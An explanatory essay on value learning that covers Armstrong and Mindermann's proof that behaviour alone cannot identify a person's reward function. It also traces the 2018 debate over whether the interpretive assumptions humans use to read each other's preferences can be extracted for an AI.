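# Can human interpretive assumptions be extracted before a value-learning algorithm exists?

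## Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

Value learning is the task of inferring what a person values from data such as their choices, statements or reactions, so that an AI can act on it. People routinely make similar inferences using theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and emotions to others and to themselves, and they agree about the results more often than not. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed extracting the assumptions behind these everyday judgements and giving them to an AI. A commenter objected that the extraction would already require a value-learning method. Their dispute starts from the problem that a person's behaviour fits many different accounts of what the person wants, however much of that behaviour an observer knows about.

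### Policies, planners and reward functions

The standard vocabulary for this difficulty comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A person's *policy* is the full map from their situations to their actions. It covers what the person would do in every circumstance, and it leaves out why. A *reward function* is a formal stand-in for the person's values, and it scores each action in each situation. Between the two sits a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward function into the policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors, such as forgetfulness, short-sighted planning and false beliefs. With p for the planner, R for the reward function and π for the policy, the relation is

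p(R) = π.

An observer of behaviour sees only the policy π, which leaves two unknowns, the planner and the reward function. Similarly, someone who knows only that two numbers multiply to 12 cannot tell what either number is. Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner and a reward function *compatible* with a policy if together they produce it. They assume the observer already knows the policy perfectly, and so can predict every action and would learn nothing from watching further. They prove that even then, every possible reward function belongs to some compatible pair, and that a preference for simple explanations does not single out the right one.

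### Alice's last hand

Armstrong illustrated the problem with a hand of poker, an example he credits to Xavier O'Rourke. Alice is playing Texas hold'em, and Bob is the only other player who hasn't folded. She has four tens. Only one pair of cards in Bob's hand would beat her, by giving him a straight flush. Bob has played with great confidence and has just raised. Alice has no money left to raise again, so she can call (match his bet and compare cards) or fold (give up the hand).

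She might think the winning pair is so rare that her own hand is almost certainly better, or she might infer from Bob's confidence that he probably has it. The obvious guess about her motive is that she wants money. But she may be more interested in taking Bob home and think that winning at poker will make him more receptive to her later, in which case she wants to lose as much to him as she can.

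| What Alice wants | What she believes | What she does | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's money | Her hand is better | Calls | She expects to win when they compare cards |
| Bob's money | Bob's hand is better | Folds | She expects to lose and keeps the rest of her money |
| To lose to Bob | Her hand is better | Folds | Comparing cards would make her win |
| To lose to Bob | Bob's hand is better | Calls | She expects to lose, and calling loses more than folding |

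A call is equally consistent with Alice wanting money and expecting to win, and with her wanting to lose and expecting to lose. If she folds, she may be protecting her money from a stronger hand, or throwing away a winning hand to please Bob. A call does rule out that she wants money and expects to lose. Her action therefore limits which beliefs and desires she could hold together, but it doesn't determine either one.

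All four Alices are rational and ordinary. In the formal vocabulary, Alice's belief about Bob's cards belongs to the planner and her desire belongs to the reward function, so an observer who knew her belief could work out her desire. Asking her about either may not help, because people have strong reasons to mislead others about poker strategy and sexual attraction.

### Watching Alice elsewhere

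A natural reply is that an observer can learn about Alice from more than one hand of cards. The observer can also see how she responds when Bob flirts with her and hear what she tells her closest friends. If she glimpses Bob's cards, the observer knows what she believes about his hand, so her next move should show what she wants. An Alice who wants the money and an Alice who wants Bob may play that one hand the same way, but they would act differently in nearly every other situation.

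Armstrong accepts this about any Alice one is likely to meet. But *Figuring out what Alice wants: non-human Alice* argues that the observer has by now assumed a good deal that nobody observed. To treat the talk with friends as evidence, the observer must assume that people are more candid with close friends than with opponents. The glimpse of the cards helps only if the observer assumes that Alice understands what she saw and uses it to get what she wants. Flirting back counts as a sign of attraction only if people generally approach what attracts them.

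These assumptions are so ordinary that they are easy to overlook. *Humans interpreting humans*, another of Armstrong's posts, gives a few more: someone who turns red, shouts and then punches you is probably angry; a drunk person is worse at carrying out long-term plans; someone close to you who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. Most people accept all of these, including the person being interpreted. Armstrong suggests that this is because humans share the same type of cognitive machinery for assessing each other, and each person reuses for others the machinery they apply to themselves. *Alignment Newsletter 38* makes a similar guess, that people are good at inferring each other's goals because they model others as planning the way they do. Both explanations are conjectures, presented without experimental support.

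Without the assumptions, Alice could want Bob and still act exactly like the money-seeking Alice in every situation. She would rebuff his flirtation, tell her friends that he bores her, and take his money whenever she has seen his cards, because her planner always turns love of Bob into the pursuit of money. No further observation of her behaviour could distinguish her from the money-seeker. Armstrong calls such agents perfectly plausible, but says they "aren't 'human' according to our models of what being human means."

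So watching Alice elsewhere does settle the matter for an observer who already holds the usual assumptions about people. Human observers do hold them, and apply them so quickly that they seem to see the conclusion directly. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong (2019) went further, arguing that "this agent has these preferences" is not a fact about the world but an interpretation that people instinctively apply to one another. One can reject that and still accept that behaviour reveals preferences only to an observer who makes assumptions about the agent. This also applies to researchers who adjust a formal model until the agent in it looks sensibly human. As Armstrong notes, they are projecting their own judgements of rationality onto the agent, and there is nothing wrong with that provided they admit it.

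### Why an AI needs a model of mistakes

An AI could avoid this problem by imitating people, which requires only their policy, and that can be learned by observing them. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reward function is still worth having when the AI must outperform humans, when it must work in new environments, and when people need to understand what it is pursuing. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah, who assembled a sequence of posts on value learning for the Alignment Forum, makes outperforming humans the defining goal. Imitation can at best match human performance, while an AI that had learned what people care about could achieve it better than they do themselves.

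Doing better requires what this literature calls a *mistake model*, an account of how a person's actions depart from their aims. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes the case for it in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He makes the task as easy as he can by giving the AI unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The AI has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants, and Christiano thought even this problem was wide open.

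Suppose a chess player wants to win but regularly loses her queen to the same trap. An AI that models her perfectly will only mimic her, so it will lose its queen in the same way. An AI that assumes she plays flawlessly will conclude that she wants to lose the queen, and may find quicker ways to lose it. To play better chess on her behalf, the AI must treat the lost queen as an error and the rest of her play as an attempt to win. The mistake model determines which parts of her policy the AI should keep and which it should discard. Christiano therefore regards it as the main task of goal inference. Classifying her behaviour wrongly is worse than not classifying it at all. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that an AI trained on human behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and then optimise for them.

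Most existing methods assume either that people act optimally or that they act optimally with some random noise, so that better actions are more likely than worse ones. Random noise is an adequate model of occasional slips, which average out, but a poor model of the chess player's repeated mistake. Under the noise model, each time she falls into the trap is further evidence that she meant to, which is why, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, repeated errors throw off the inference. Christiano allows that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains, where people behave almost rationally. He thinks they may work for driving from one point to another, but does not expect them to work for designing a city or running a company.

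Ordinary machine learning can't be relied on to learn the correct mistake model, because it selects models by how accurately they predict the data. "She wants to win and overlooks the trap" and "she wants to lose her queen" can predict exactly the same moves, so they can be equally accurate. Christiano doesn't think writing the mistake model by hand would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

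Anchoring shows how much the judgement that someone has made a mistake depends on things outside their behaviour. People who have just heard a high but irrelevant number offer more for a product than people who have heard a low one, and almost everyone calls this a bias. In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, Armstrong imagines the same shift in offers when the seller compliments or insults the buyer instead, and again when that exchange will be broadcast to the world. He regards the shift as a bias in the original case, perfectly rational in the broadcast case, and somewhere in between when the compliment is not broadcast. (He ran no experiment and was guessing how people would behave.) The price changes in the same way each time, but people judge the change by whether they think its cause is something a person may reasonably care about. A commenter added that someone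 who simply enjoyed anchoring on numbers might pay extra for the pleasure. Hardly anyone believes such a person exists, but the purchases alone would not rule it out.

A mistake model can be as short as a sentence. In the discussion under his post, Shah describes one implicit in a commenter's proposal, which is that anything people do may be a mistake except what they say about how they want their lives to go. The commenter replied that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his life to go, too. Shah agreed that the model was not correct, but thought it might still lead to values close enough to the true ones for things to go very well.

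### What one assumption can do

Shah's one-sentence model is a *normative assumption*, which is an assumption about a person's values or errors that observation alone cannot establish, used to choose between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong's simplest worked example, in *Normative assumptions: regret*, is the assumption that stated regret is accurate.

A person receives by chance either a sword or an iPhone. After the sword they always say "I'm happy with my gift", and after the phone they always say "I'm unhappy with my gift". Four numbers describe what they might value:

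- α is how much more they value the sword than the phone, and is negative if they prefer the phone.
- β is how much they like uttering "I'm happy" rather than "I'm unhappy", whatever the gift.
- γ is the additional liking for "I'm happy" when they have the sword.
- δ is the additional liking for "I'm happy" when they have the phone.

The two sentences count here as actions with no built-in meaning. A fully rational person will talk in the way described only if β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0. A fully anti-rational person, who always picks the action with the lowest reward, will do so only if both inequalities are reversed. Neither condition includes α. Chance chose the gift, so the person's actions give no evidence of which one they wanted. They may have wanted the phone and just enjoy saying "I'm happy" when a sword is present.

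The normative assumption that α is above zero rules out every explanation in which the person preferred the phone, which no number of observed sentences could have done. In probabilistic terms, it changes how much weight an observer gives to rival explanations before seeing the evidence.

One odd possibility remains, an anti-rational person who wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and botches the lie every time. Armstrong next lets the person influence which gift arrives. Someone who tries to get the sword and then claims to be happy with it looks rational, while someone who tries to avoid it and then claims the same looks anti-rational. More complicated planners can still fit the behaviour, such as one that is competent at getting gifts and hopeless at lying, but they become more and more contrived over many variations of the experiment. A preference for simple explanations could not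 identify anyone's values on its own, but once an assumption is in place, it begins to count against these planners.

Stated regret is often inaccurate. When someone thanks a beloved but formal relative for a present, the thanks are poor evidence of what they think of the present. One commenter imagined a person who regrets every choice they make, whose regret would reveal nothing about their preferences. The assumption therefore needs exceptions. If these depend on context, the observer must again separate complicated errors from real values, and the assumption loses the advantage of simplicity unless somebody can specify in detail when it applies. Armstrong does not think a normative assumption can be correct or incorrect in the usual sense. He treats it as part of the definition of what the person values, to be judged by whether people find the definition a good one. Another commenter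 pointed out that this view depends on there being no moral facts for the definition to match, which the post does not defend.

Regret is only one candidate. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* adds the statements people make when they have little reason to lie, the stories they tell about themselves, the way they sort their own emotions, and the structure of the process that produces their behaviour, which Armstrong explored by writing Alice out as an algorithm. He admits that the list looks ad hoc. It is also unclear how long the list would have to be. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few assumptions and some labelled examples are enough, and the title also mentions a pessimistic one. People often agree when they judge others to be irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share normative assumptions.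 An AI that is to interpret people as they interpret each other would need those assumptions or something close to them. A record of behaviour cannot supply them by itself, so the AI's designers have to decide where else to get them.

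## The proposal to extract human assumptions and the objection to it

Armstrong proposed extracting the interpretive assumptions people already make and using them to infer human values. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he called value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice." He and Mindermann had proved the impossibility, but he thought the task was doable because people interpret one another with much the same assumptions. Researchers would therefore not need to find a principled solution to value learning or work out the necessary assumptions in the abstract. They would still have to resolve the contradictions within human values, which Armstrong expected to be messy but feasible.

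He and the commenter who objected argued it out under the post, and Armstrong gave up part of his claim along the way.

### Treating people's judgements as evidence

Armstrong's post does not list the shared assumptions, but he gave a general version in *Humans interpreting humans*, published by February 2019. His normative assumption is that, for any two humans H and G, G's models of what H prefers and how rational H is are informative about H. If G thinks that H wants to go home, that is evidence that H does. If G thinks H is too drunk to plan the journey, then H's route is a poor guide to where H was trying to go. The first judgement concerns H's reward function and the second concerns H's planner. An observer who accepts the assumption therefore has separate evidence about each, which H's behaviour alone does not provide.

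The assumption depends on agreement between people's models of each other, which Armstrong acknowledges is imperfect. This agreement varies between cultures and individuals, and even one person's judgements are not always consistent.

The assumption that G's opinion of H is informative is weak, because it doesn't specify how much weight that opinion deserves or whose opinion should prevail when two observers disagree. It also applies only to humans. A human observer would wrongly see a bias in an agent who simply enjoys anchored prices, and Armstrong accounts for this error by saying that such an agent is not human. That explanation works for an imaginary agent, but a real person with a very odd taste would still be human, and the people around them would still misread it.

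One reader of *Humans interpreting humans* was unsure how much the agreement proves. People's skill at modelling each other suggests that evolution made human goals easy for others to reconstruct, which is encouraging. But the things people call goals might be signals that only other humans can interpret. When one person is angry with another, both understand the situation, but an outside observer could not tell whether it was a friend's passing tantrum, a commitment to kill, or a scene from a play. If this concern is right, an AI could learn to repeat people's verdicts, even where people agree almost completely, and still learn very little about what those verdicts mean.

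The assumption lets an AI use G's model of H once it has that model, but it doesn't provide a way to get the model out of G, who is also a human with hidden beliefs, motives and errors. The 2018 argument was mostly about this further gap.

### Two questions and two replies

The critic under *Figuring out what Alice wants* asked how anyone could extract the assumptions without already having a value-learning algorithm. They also asked why the algorithms or parameters people use to infer each other's values should be easier to learn than the values themselves.

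Armstrong first replied that the parameters are reusable. Once an AI has them, it can learn any human's values, whereas learning one person's values does not give it anyone else's. The critic agreed that this might reduce the total amount of computation, but did not see why starting with the parameters would be conceptually easier. The critic seems right on this point. Armstrong had given a good reason to want the parameters but had not answered the critic's question about how to get them. If nobody can yet interpret one person, it doesn't help to know that the method, once found, will work on everyone.

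Armstrong's second, more ambitious reply was that the parameters are part of the definition of human values. He argued that an AI can't simply "learn human values", because there is no such thing in the world to learn, but it can learn what humans model each other's values and rationality to be. If he is right, the critic's comparison between learning the parameters and learning the values fails, because the values are not fully specified until the parameters are.

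The critic answered with an example. Suppose I think you have values X, but you actually have values Y, and I would realize this if I reflected for longer. An AI that learns the model behind my current opinion will conclude that you have values X. To conclude that you have values Y, it must also know that I am a bounded agent, one with limited time, information and reasoning ability, and how I am bounded.

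Suppose that in the poker game Bob is convinced Alice only wants his money, but with another week to think about it he would realise she was losing to him on purpose. An AI that has extracted Bob's view of Alice will protect her winnings. To do better, it needs to know which of Bob's judgements about her are mistakes. It therefore needs a mistake model of Bob as an interpreter, in addition to one of Alice, just as it needed one of the chess player who kept losing her queen.

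Armstrong asked what it meant to say that you "actually" have values Y. The critic admitted to not knowing, but offered what they called a pseudo-definition that works sometimes: your values are Y if I would conclude that they are Y after a lot of time, reflection and information. This doesn't help the person doing the reflecting, who can't know the result in advance. The critic thought that "values" was still a pre-formal concept, represented somehow in people's brains but hard to extract or state precisely. They were much firmer in rejecting any design in which the AI acted as if you had values X just because somebody's current models implied it, since that person might have bad information or an incoherent philosophy.

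The example is a problem for the proposal even without a definition of Y. People change their minds about what others want, and they usually regard the later view as a correction. If the parameters define a person's values but give X on Monday and Y on Friday, the definition needs a rule for choosing between the days, and the judgements themselves don't supply one.

Another comment in the thread proposes solving this by examining a human brain to see how it models other humans, then extracting the whole algorithm that does so. If run for long enough, the algorithm would output Y, even though the person it came from currently believes X. The idea is attractive because the AI would just run the interpreter for longer and would not need a separate account of its limits. However, more time corrects only the errors that the algorithm tends to correct. Someone still has to decide what information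 to feed it, when to stop, and how to tell reflection from drift. Armstrong also objected to defining values as whatever people would state after reflection.

A different comment was less hopeful about what could be found in the brain. It argued that humans probably model other humans by simulating them, so the normative assumption they use may be little more than "humans are humans". People can apply that assumption effortlessly because they have a human mind to run the simulation on, but an AI that extracted the assumption without such a mind would have learned almost nothing.

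### What Armstrong conceded

Armstrong then restated his approach as two tasks. The first is to find the components of preferences in the human brain, which he called proto-preferences. The second is to combine them in a way that respects the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, such as wishing to care less about status. He needed the first task because his proof with Mindermann meant that the definition of a preference has to rest on something other than behaviour.

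He thought the critic mainly feared that an AI built around people's current preferences would prevent moral improvement, and he shared that fear. So he wanted the second task to give weight to meta-preferences and to broad wishes, such as wanting everyone to live happy and worthwhile lives. He was very reluctant to discard any proto-preference, even one that the person's meta-preferences would normally overrule. He preferred to keep it at a very low weight, because once discarding them becomes a habit, it is impossible to know where it will stop.

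The critic found this overall approach reasonable but said that proto-preferences are not identifiable, meaning that the available data do not uniquely determine them. They had read the original post as an attempt to get around this problem by studying how humans infer each other's preferences. They argued that this would not help, because the algorithms people use to learn each other's proto-preferences are "just as unidentifiable as proto-preferences." The critic then quoted the two sentences in which Armstrong had said that nobody needs a principled solution and that extraction is enough, and asked whether he still endorsed them.

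He called the second sentence somewhat poorly phrased and agreed that extracting the normative assumptions humans make is "no easier than extracting proto-preferences". But he denied that extracting proto-preferences is insoluble. It means finding out how people model their own situations and what they judge better or worse within those models, and he saw no reason why this should be unidentifiable. He therefore treated both extractions as hard but not hopeless. However, "no easier" is compatible with "harder", and a method for reading people's proto-preferences would not automatically recover the assumptions they apply to each other.

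Armstrong also distinguished between a definition and a method. Proto-preferences define the components of a person's preferences, while stated preferences, observed choices, brain scans and other people's inferences are methods for finding those components. With the definition, we can tell when a method has stopped working, for example when people whose statements about themselves were a good guide now have a reason to lie.

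This is in tension with his second reply, where he treated the parameters people use to interpret each other as part of what human values are. He now treats the way people infer each other's preferences as one method among several, to be set aside where it fails. He could hold both views if shared human assumptions determine that proto-preferences are the right things to count, and other people's opinions only help to locate them, but he did not state this explicitly in the thread. The change matters for his original proposal because if other people's inferences are only a method, an AI with a better method could do without them.

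### Proto-preferences

The critic was still unsure what a proto-preference was, and pointed out that Armstrong had co-written a proof that preferences are unidentifiable. If proto-preferences were simply preferences in the moment, the proof would apply to them unchanged. The critic asked Armstrong what his algorithm for identifying them was, if he had one.

Armstrong did not claim to have a full definition of a proto-preference, but he gave his current one in *Figuring out what Alice wants*. Humans often build full or partial models of real or hypothetical situations. Within a model, they label some actions, outcomes or possibilities as better or worse than others, or sometimes just as good or bad. A proto-preference is the model together with the label. Meta-preferences are the same type of thing and differ only in what the model is about.

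Suppose a woman imagines herself at a party next Friday and feels that it would be better to stay at home. The imagined party, labelled with that feeling, is a proto-preference, and she has it whether or not she goes. The definition therefore doesn't depend on behaviour, and two people who both go to the party can have different proto-preferences if different things are going on in their heads. Armstrong argued that the impossibility proof doesn't apply to proto-preferences because it treats people with the same policy as the same, and he referred the critic to a toy algorithm he had written to illustrate the point. He had introduced that work, in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, as very preliminary and had hoped that others would soon supersede it.

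Looking inside the head still requires a normative assumption, because nothing in the woman's brain establishes that her reluctance on Monday is part of what she really wants. Armstrong acknowledges that he assumes people's proto-preferences correspond to their actual preferences once someone has combined them properly.

Much of Armstrong's later work dealt with how to combine proto-preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a response to the agenda he published in June 2019, describes "partial preferences" that closely resemble the thread's proto-preferences. Each is a simple judgement that A is better than B, attached to the mental model the person was using at the time. The agenda's procedure sorts these judgements by meta-level and combines them from the top down, and the procedure is revised after each level. It ends with a utility function, which is a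 single rule for scoring entire histories of the world.

The critic called the 2018 definition "usefully specific" and listed six concerns. One was that a person's mental map suits the place where the person is. An AI in a different place needs a different map, so it should copy the way the person builds maps and attaches labels, and apply that to new information. But this also copies the person's errors. If someone's ideas about engineering are too confused for them to invent nanotechnology, an AI that copies their ideas won't invent it either. The project aims to do better than humans, so the AI would need to use its own better ideas. It would then have to translate the person's labels from their map to its own, and the critic asked how it would do that.

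The critic also expected the models to fail when an AI used them heavily. An AI that searches through many more actions than a person would will keep finding strange cases where the person's labels give bad answers. And the models get much of their meaning from the person's senses, reflexes, tools and social surroundings, all of which the AI would presumably replace. The critic also doubted that neuroscience could find such models in a brain any time soon.

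Armstrong replied with the example of the thought "if someone is drowning, I should help them". Its terms are vague labels for complicated categories, and an AI would have to work out what they cover before acting. The AI can treat the preference as strong in the central cases, which are clearer, and weaker towards the edges, where meta-preferences begin to matter more. He expected "I should help them" to break down further into "they should be helped" and "I should get the credit for helping them". The AI should therefore first try to enable the would-be rescuer to carry out the rescue and, if that fails, do it itself, by nanotechnology or any other means. The would-be rescuer never had to imagine nanotechnology, because they labelled the rescue itself as better. This is a fair answer about tools, but it still relies on the AI matching the person's word "help" to the right events in its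 own, much larger model of the world. The critic had already described Armstrong's posts on that matching problem as gestures towards something that might one day become a solution.

The last of the six concerns was that the identifiability problem recurs in another form. Somebody has to decide which things in a brain count as "my models" and "my labels". When I model you, I run a small copy of you in my head, and that copy has its own models and labels. An AI that mistook them for mine would attribute your wishes to me. This matters for Armstrong's original proposal because a person's assumptions about other people operate in these copies. An AI must therefore be able to identify the copies, whether to exclude them when looking for my values or to study them when looking for my interpretive assumptions. The critic added that someone must also decide how far reflexes embody values. Armstrong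 thought they don't, but that a person's attitude towards their own reflexes is a valid meta-preference.

Despite these objections, the critic wrote that the value-learning approach they were most optimistic about was finding labelled mental models inside people, with much better cognitive science than existed in 2018. They still did not accept that extracting people's assumptions about each other offers a shortcut.

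### What data would reveal mistakes?

A separate discussion under *Figuring out what Alice wants* approached the proposal through mistake models. One commenter was optimistic because people are good at inferring each other's preferences, and read the post as a plan to learn the mistake model from how they do it. The commenter thought it plausible that this avoided the impossibility proof, but wasn't sure. The next commenter asked what data the mistake model would be learned from. The data would probably be a subset of the full human policy, and the proof already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. So the observer would need some assumption about how the data reveal mistakes.

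People's remarks about one another are part of their behavior, just as their choices are, though they feel like a different kind of evidence. When Bob says "Alice shouldn't have folded", the remark belongs to his policy along with his bets. Like the anti-rational owner of the sword, Bob might want to misdescribe Alice and fail every time. Shah agreed on the podcast AXRP (2020) that nobody can rule out such perfectly self-defeating agents without additional assumptions. An AI can treat Bob's remark as evidence of Alice's error only if it assumes that people are generally sincere and competent when they talk about mistakes.

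Armstrong replied that he had constructed two algorithms that produce the same outputs but to which people would attribute different preferences. An algorithm's internal structure contains information that its policy does not, so the proof does not apply to methods that use that structure. This answers the question for data from inside the head, but an AI that learns from the judgements people voice about each other still needs something like the assumption that one human's model of another is informative.

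### Three readings of the objection

The bootstrapping objection can mean three things, and a good answer to one may leave the others untouched.

The objection can mean that the procedure is circular. To find out what G assumes about H, an AI has to interpret what G says and does, but it needs G's assumptions to interpret people. If that is right, extraction can never begin. A procedure that recovered interpretive assumptions without relying on any would refute the objection. One that started from a few crude assumptions and used them to find better ones would at least weaken it, since a poor value learner would then be enough to build a good one.

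Armstrong and Shah later disagreed over a case much like this. In a comment preserved in *All of Stuart_Armstrong's Comments + Replies*, Armstrong doubted that a hypothetical helper, also named Alice, could help a sufficiently strange alien, because without an alien theory of mind she would only be projecting human assumptions onto its behaviour and statements. Shah replied that her first job would be to learn the alien theory of mind, and that she should act very conservatively until she had. He would be surprised if a very intelligent Alice could not learn it, despite the impossibility proof. Neither of them described how she would learn it. An AI that does not share human cognitive machinery is in much the same position when it tries to understand people.

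On another reading, the problem is that the assumptions are unidentifiable. An AI might have a workable procedure and complete records of how people judge each other, and still find several sets of assumptions that fit the records equally well but disagree about what somebody wants. More computing power would not help it choose between them. It would need a new kind of data or a further normative assumption. The critic stated this version of the objection most flatly, and it has formal support if the proof about values also applies to the algorithms that people use to infer values.

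The mildest version of the objection is that extraction might be possible, and give a unique answer, but be just as hard as learning values directly. Armstrong accepted this version, at least for the comparison with proto-preferences. It does less harm to his proposal than the other two would, since parameters that work for everyone may be worth having even if they are no easier to find than one person's values. Whether extraction is just as hard is also partly an empirical question. People constantly talk about what other people want, and records of that talk are much easier to collect than records of brain activity. In 2018 neither Armstrong nor the critic had a working method for either kind of extraction, so they were comparing the difficulty of two tasks that nobody had done.

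## What the impossibility proof implies for interpretive assumptions

The critic's broadest claim was that nobody can identify the algorithms people use to interpret each other, just as nobody can identify the values those algorithms are about. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers only values, so the claim needs a separate argument. Their proof carries over to interpretive algorithms with few changes, but only for methods that rely on what people say and do.

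### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person's surroundings as a set of states, with a finite number of actions and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Reward functions give scores between −1 and 1, and a planner can be any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. As before, a planner p and a reward function R explain the policy π if p(R) = π.

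The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof is that one such planner returns π for every reward function, including R.

The paper calls this proof trivial. The proof depends entirely on letting the planner be any function. A planner that ignores its reward function is a ridiculous model of a person, but no observation of the person contradicts it. Observation rules out a planner only if no reward function would make that planner produce π, so it restricts planners only slightly more than it restricts reward functions.

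Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward is harmless, because the person's preferences stay in the same order. Two reward functions can also lead to the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another, but an observer can tell them apart by watching a perfectly rational agent in enough environments. Observing more environments doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the theorem, because π already covers every situation and the planner reproduces all of it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's argument that what ought to be can't be derived from what is. An observer can't infer what a person wants from what the person does without a premise about how wants produce actions.

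### How costly a wrong guess can be

A result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply to this problem, limits how well an AI that doesn't know the reward function can avoid the worst outcomes by acting cautiously. The *regret* of a policy is how much value it loses compared with the best policy for the true reward function. If M is the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function, then every policy has a regret of at least M/2 for some reward function.

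If the best policy under a reward function R earns M more than the worst, the AI's policy has a regret of at least M/2 under either R or −R. If it falls at least M/2 short of the best policy, its regret under R is at least M/2. Otherwise, it earns at least M/2 more than the worst policy. That worst policy is the best one under −R, and the AI falls at least M/2 short of it. Since every reward function fits the person's behaviour, the AI can't exclude either R or −R.

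Suppose an AI has to play Alice's last hand of poker for her. If she wants the money, calling is worth 1 to her and folding is worth −1. If she wants to lose, these values are reversed. Whether the AI calls or folds, it risks a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever she wants, which is half the maximum, and no other method has a better worst case. This bound applies to an AI that has no idea which reward functions are likelier than others. Any information about that would help, but the AI can't get it from behaviour.

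### Why simplicity does not help

Results of this kind are common in the theory of learning, and researchers usually escape them by preferring simple hypotheses to complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails here. They start with three pairs that explain any policy and that nobody would accept as an account of a person. Applied to the chess player who keeps losing her queen, they look like this:

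| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the chess player |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | She wants nothing, and would make the same moves whatever she wanted |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | She wants to make exactly the moves she makes, including the one that loses her queen |
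| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | She hates every move she makes, and always picks the one she hates most |

None of these planners contains a useful model of human mistakes. Under the indifferent and greedy planners, the human never makes a mistake, and under the anti-greedy planner, every action the human takes is a mistake.

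The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Take any pair that explains π, including the one people would consider right. A program that generates the pair can also generate π, because it only has to run the planner on the reward function. A few more lines turn π into any of the three pairs in the table. With K for complexity and c for the length of the extra lines,

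K(pair in the table) ≤ K(any pair that explains π) + c.

All three are about as simple as an explanation of π can be, so a preference for simplicity will favour them unless the right pair is just as simple.

Even if it were, a fourth pair, (−p, −R), would remain. The planner −p treats each reward function as its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R therefore gives p(R), which is π. If Alice competently pursues money, saying that she incompetently pursues poverty fits her behavior equally well, and the description is only two minus signs longer. This pair is more dangerous than the three in the table because it keeps all the detail of the right account but reverses every value, so an AI that adopted it would work against everything she wants.

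The result depends on the programming language used. It is false in a language where the single character "0" stands for the right pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Switching between two given languages changes complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to languages in which the conversions between pairs are short. The excluded languages are little use to an AI designer, who would have to know the person's values already to design one that favours them, and choosing that language would itself be a normative assumption.

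The paper's first appendix considers other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than π itself. It rules out the other two only if planners can't read the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or the reward function doesn't help either, because each pair in the table keeps one of them extremely simple. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but using the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others could divide the complexity in any proportion.

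### How much information the right explanation needs

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the right pair is much more complicated than the ones in the table. They present this as a conjecture because proving it would require a formal definition of "right", and having that definition would nearly solve the problem.

Part of the argument is that mistakes are harder to describe than to notice. Anyone can call anchoring a bias, but a planner has to include its exact size for each person and product, and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Like social skill, judging rationality feels easy to people but is very hard to write down as an algorithm.

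They also argue that the right pair contains choices that the policy doesn't settle. In a study by Joan Miller, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a puzzle in choosing between gambles, the participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values. An explanation of Alice therefore depends partly on the person who gives it, through factors such as their culture, their personality and what they heard that day. This is a problem for a project that hopes to extract *the* human interpretive assumptions, because even a method that worked perfectly on one observer would return only that observer's assumptions on that day.

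The paper's last reason is that people have tried to define rational behaviour for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that separates it from error. That is weak evidence, since the rule might be simple and still hard to find. But the case against simplicity doesn't depend on this reason, because simplicity couldn't rule out the sign-flipped pair even if such a rule existed.

Armstrong put the argument more briefly in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. A person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their full policy, so nobody can deduce them from the policy alone, and normative assumptions have to supply the rest. For example, Alice's policy includes the fact that she calls, but a planner and reward function also determine whether calling was a mistake.

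A commenter objected that behaviour also contains a great deal of information, most of it irrelevant to what the person wants, and that explaining it by beliefs and desires simplifies it. The reply was that "people are always fully rational and do what they want" explains all behaviour and is simpler than any explanation that includes biases. The commenter is right about everyday explanations, since "she wanted to get home" leaves out nearly everything about how she walked. But a planner and a reward function must together reproduce every step, so they contain at least as much information as the policy. For everyday explanations, the argument needs a different premise, that no short rule picks out the right summary of a policy, which is also a conjecture.

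The missing information might not take long to specify. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that designers could tell an AI that already understood human concepts to read a collection of psychology research and treat it as roughly true. A commenter asked whether this would yield the right assumptions. The reply was that it would not, but that it would get much closer than other approaches and might be possible to refine.

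### Why the theorem seems wrong

Armstrong at first found the result counterintuitive, as many people do, because people seem able to infer someone's preferences from behaviour. That person often confirms the estimate, and it usually helps predict what they do next.

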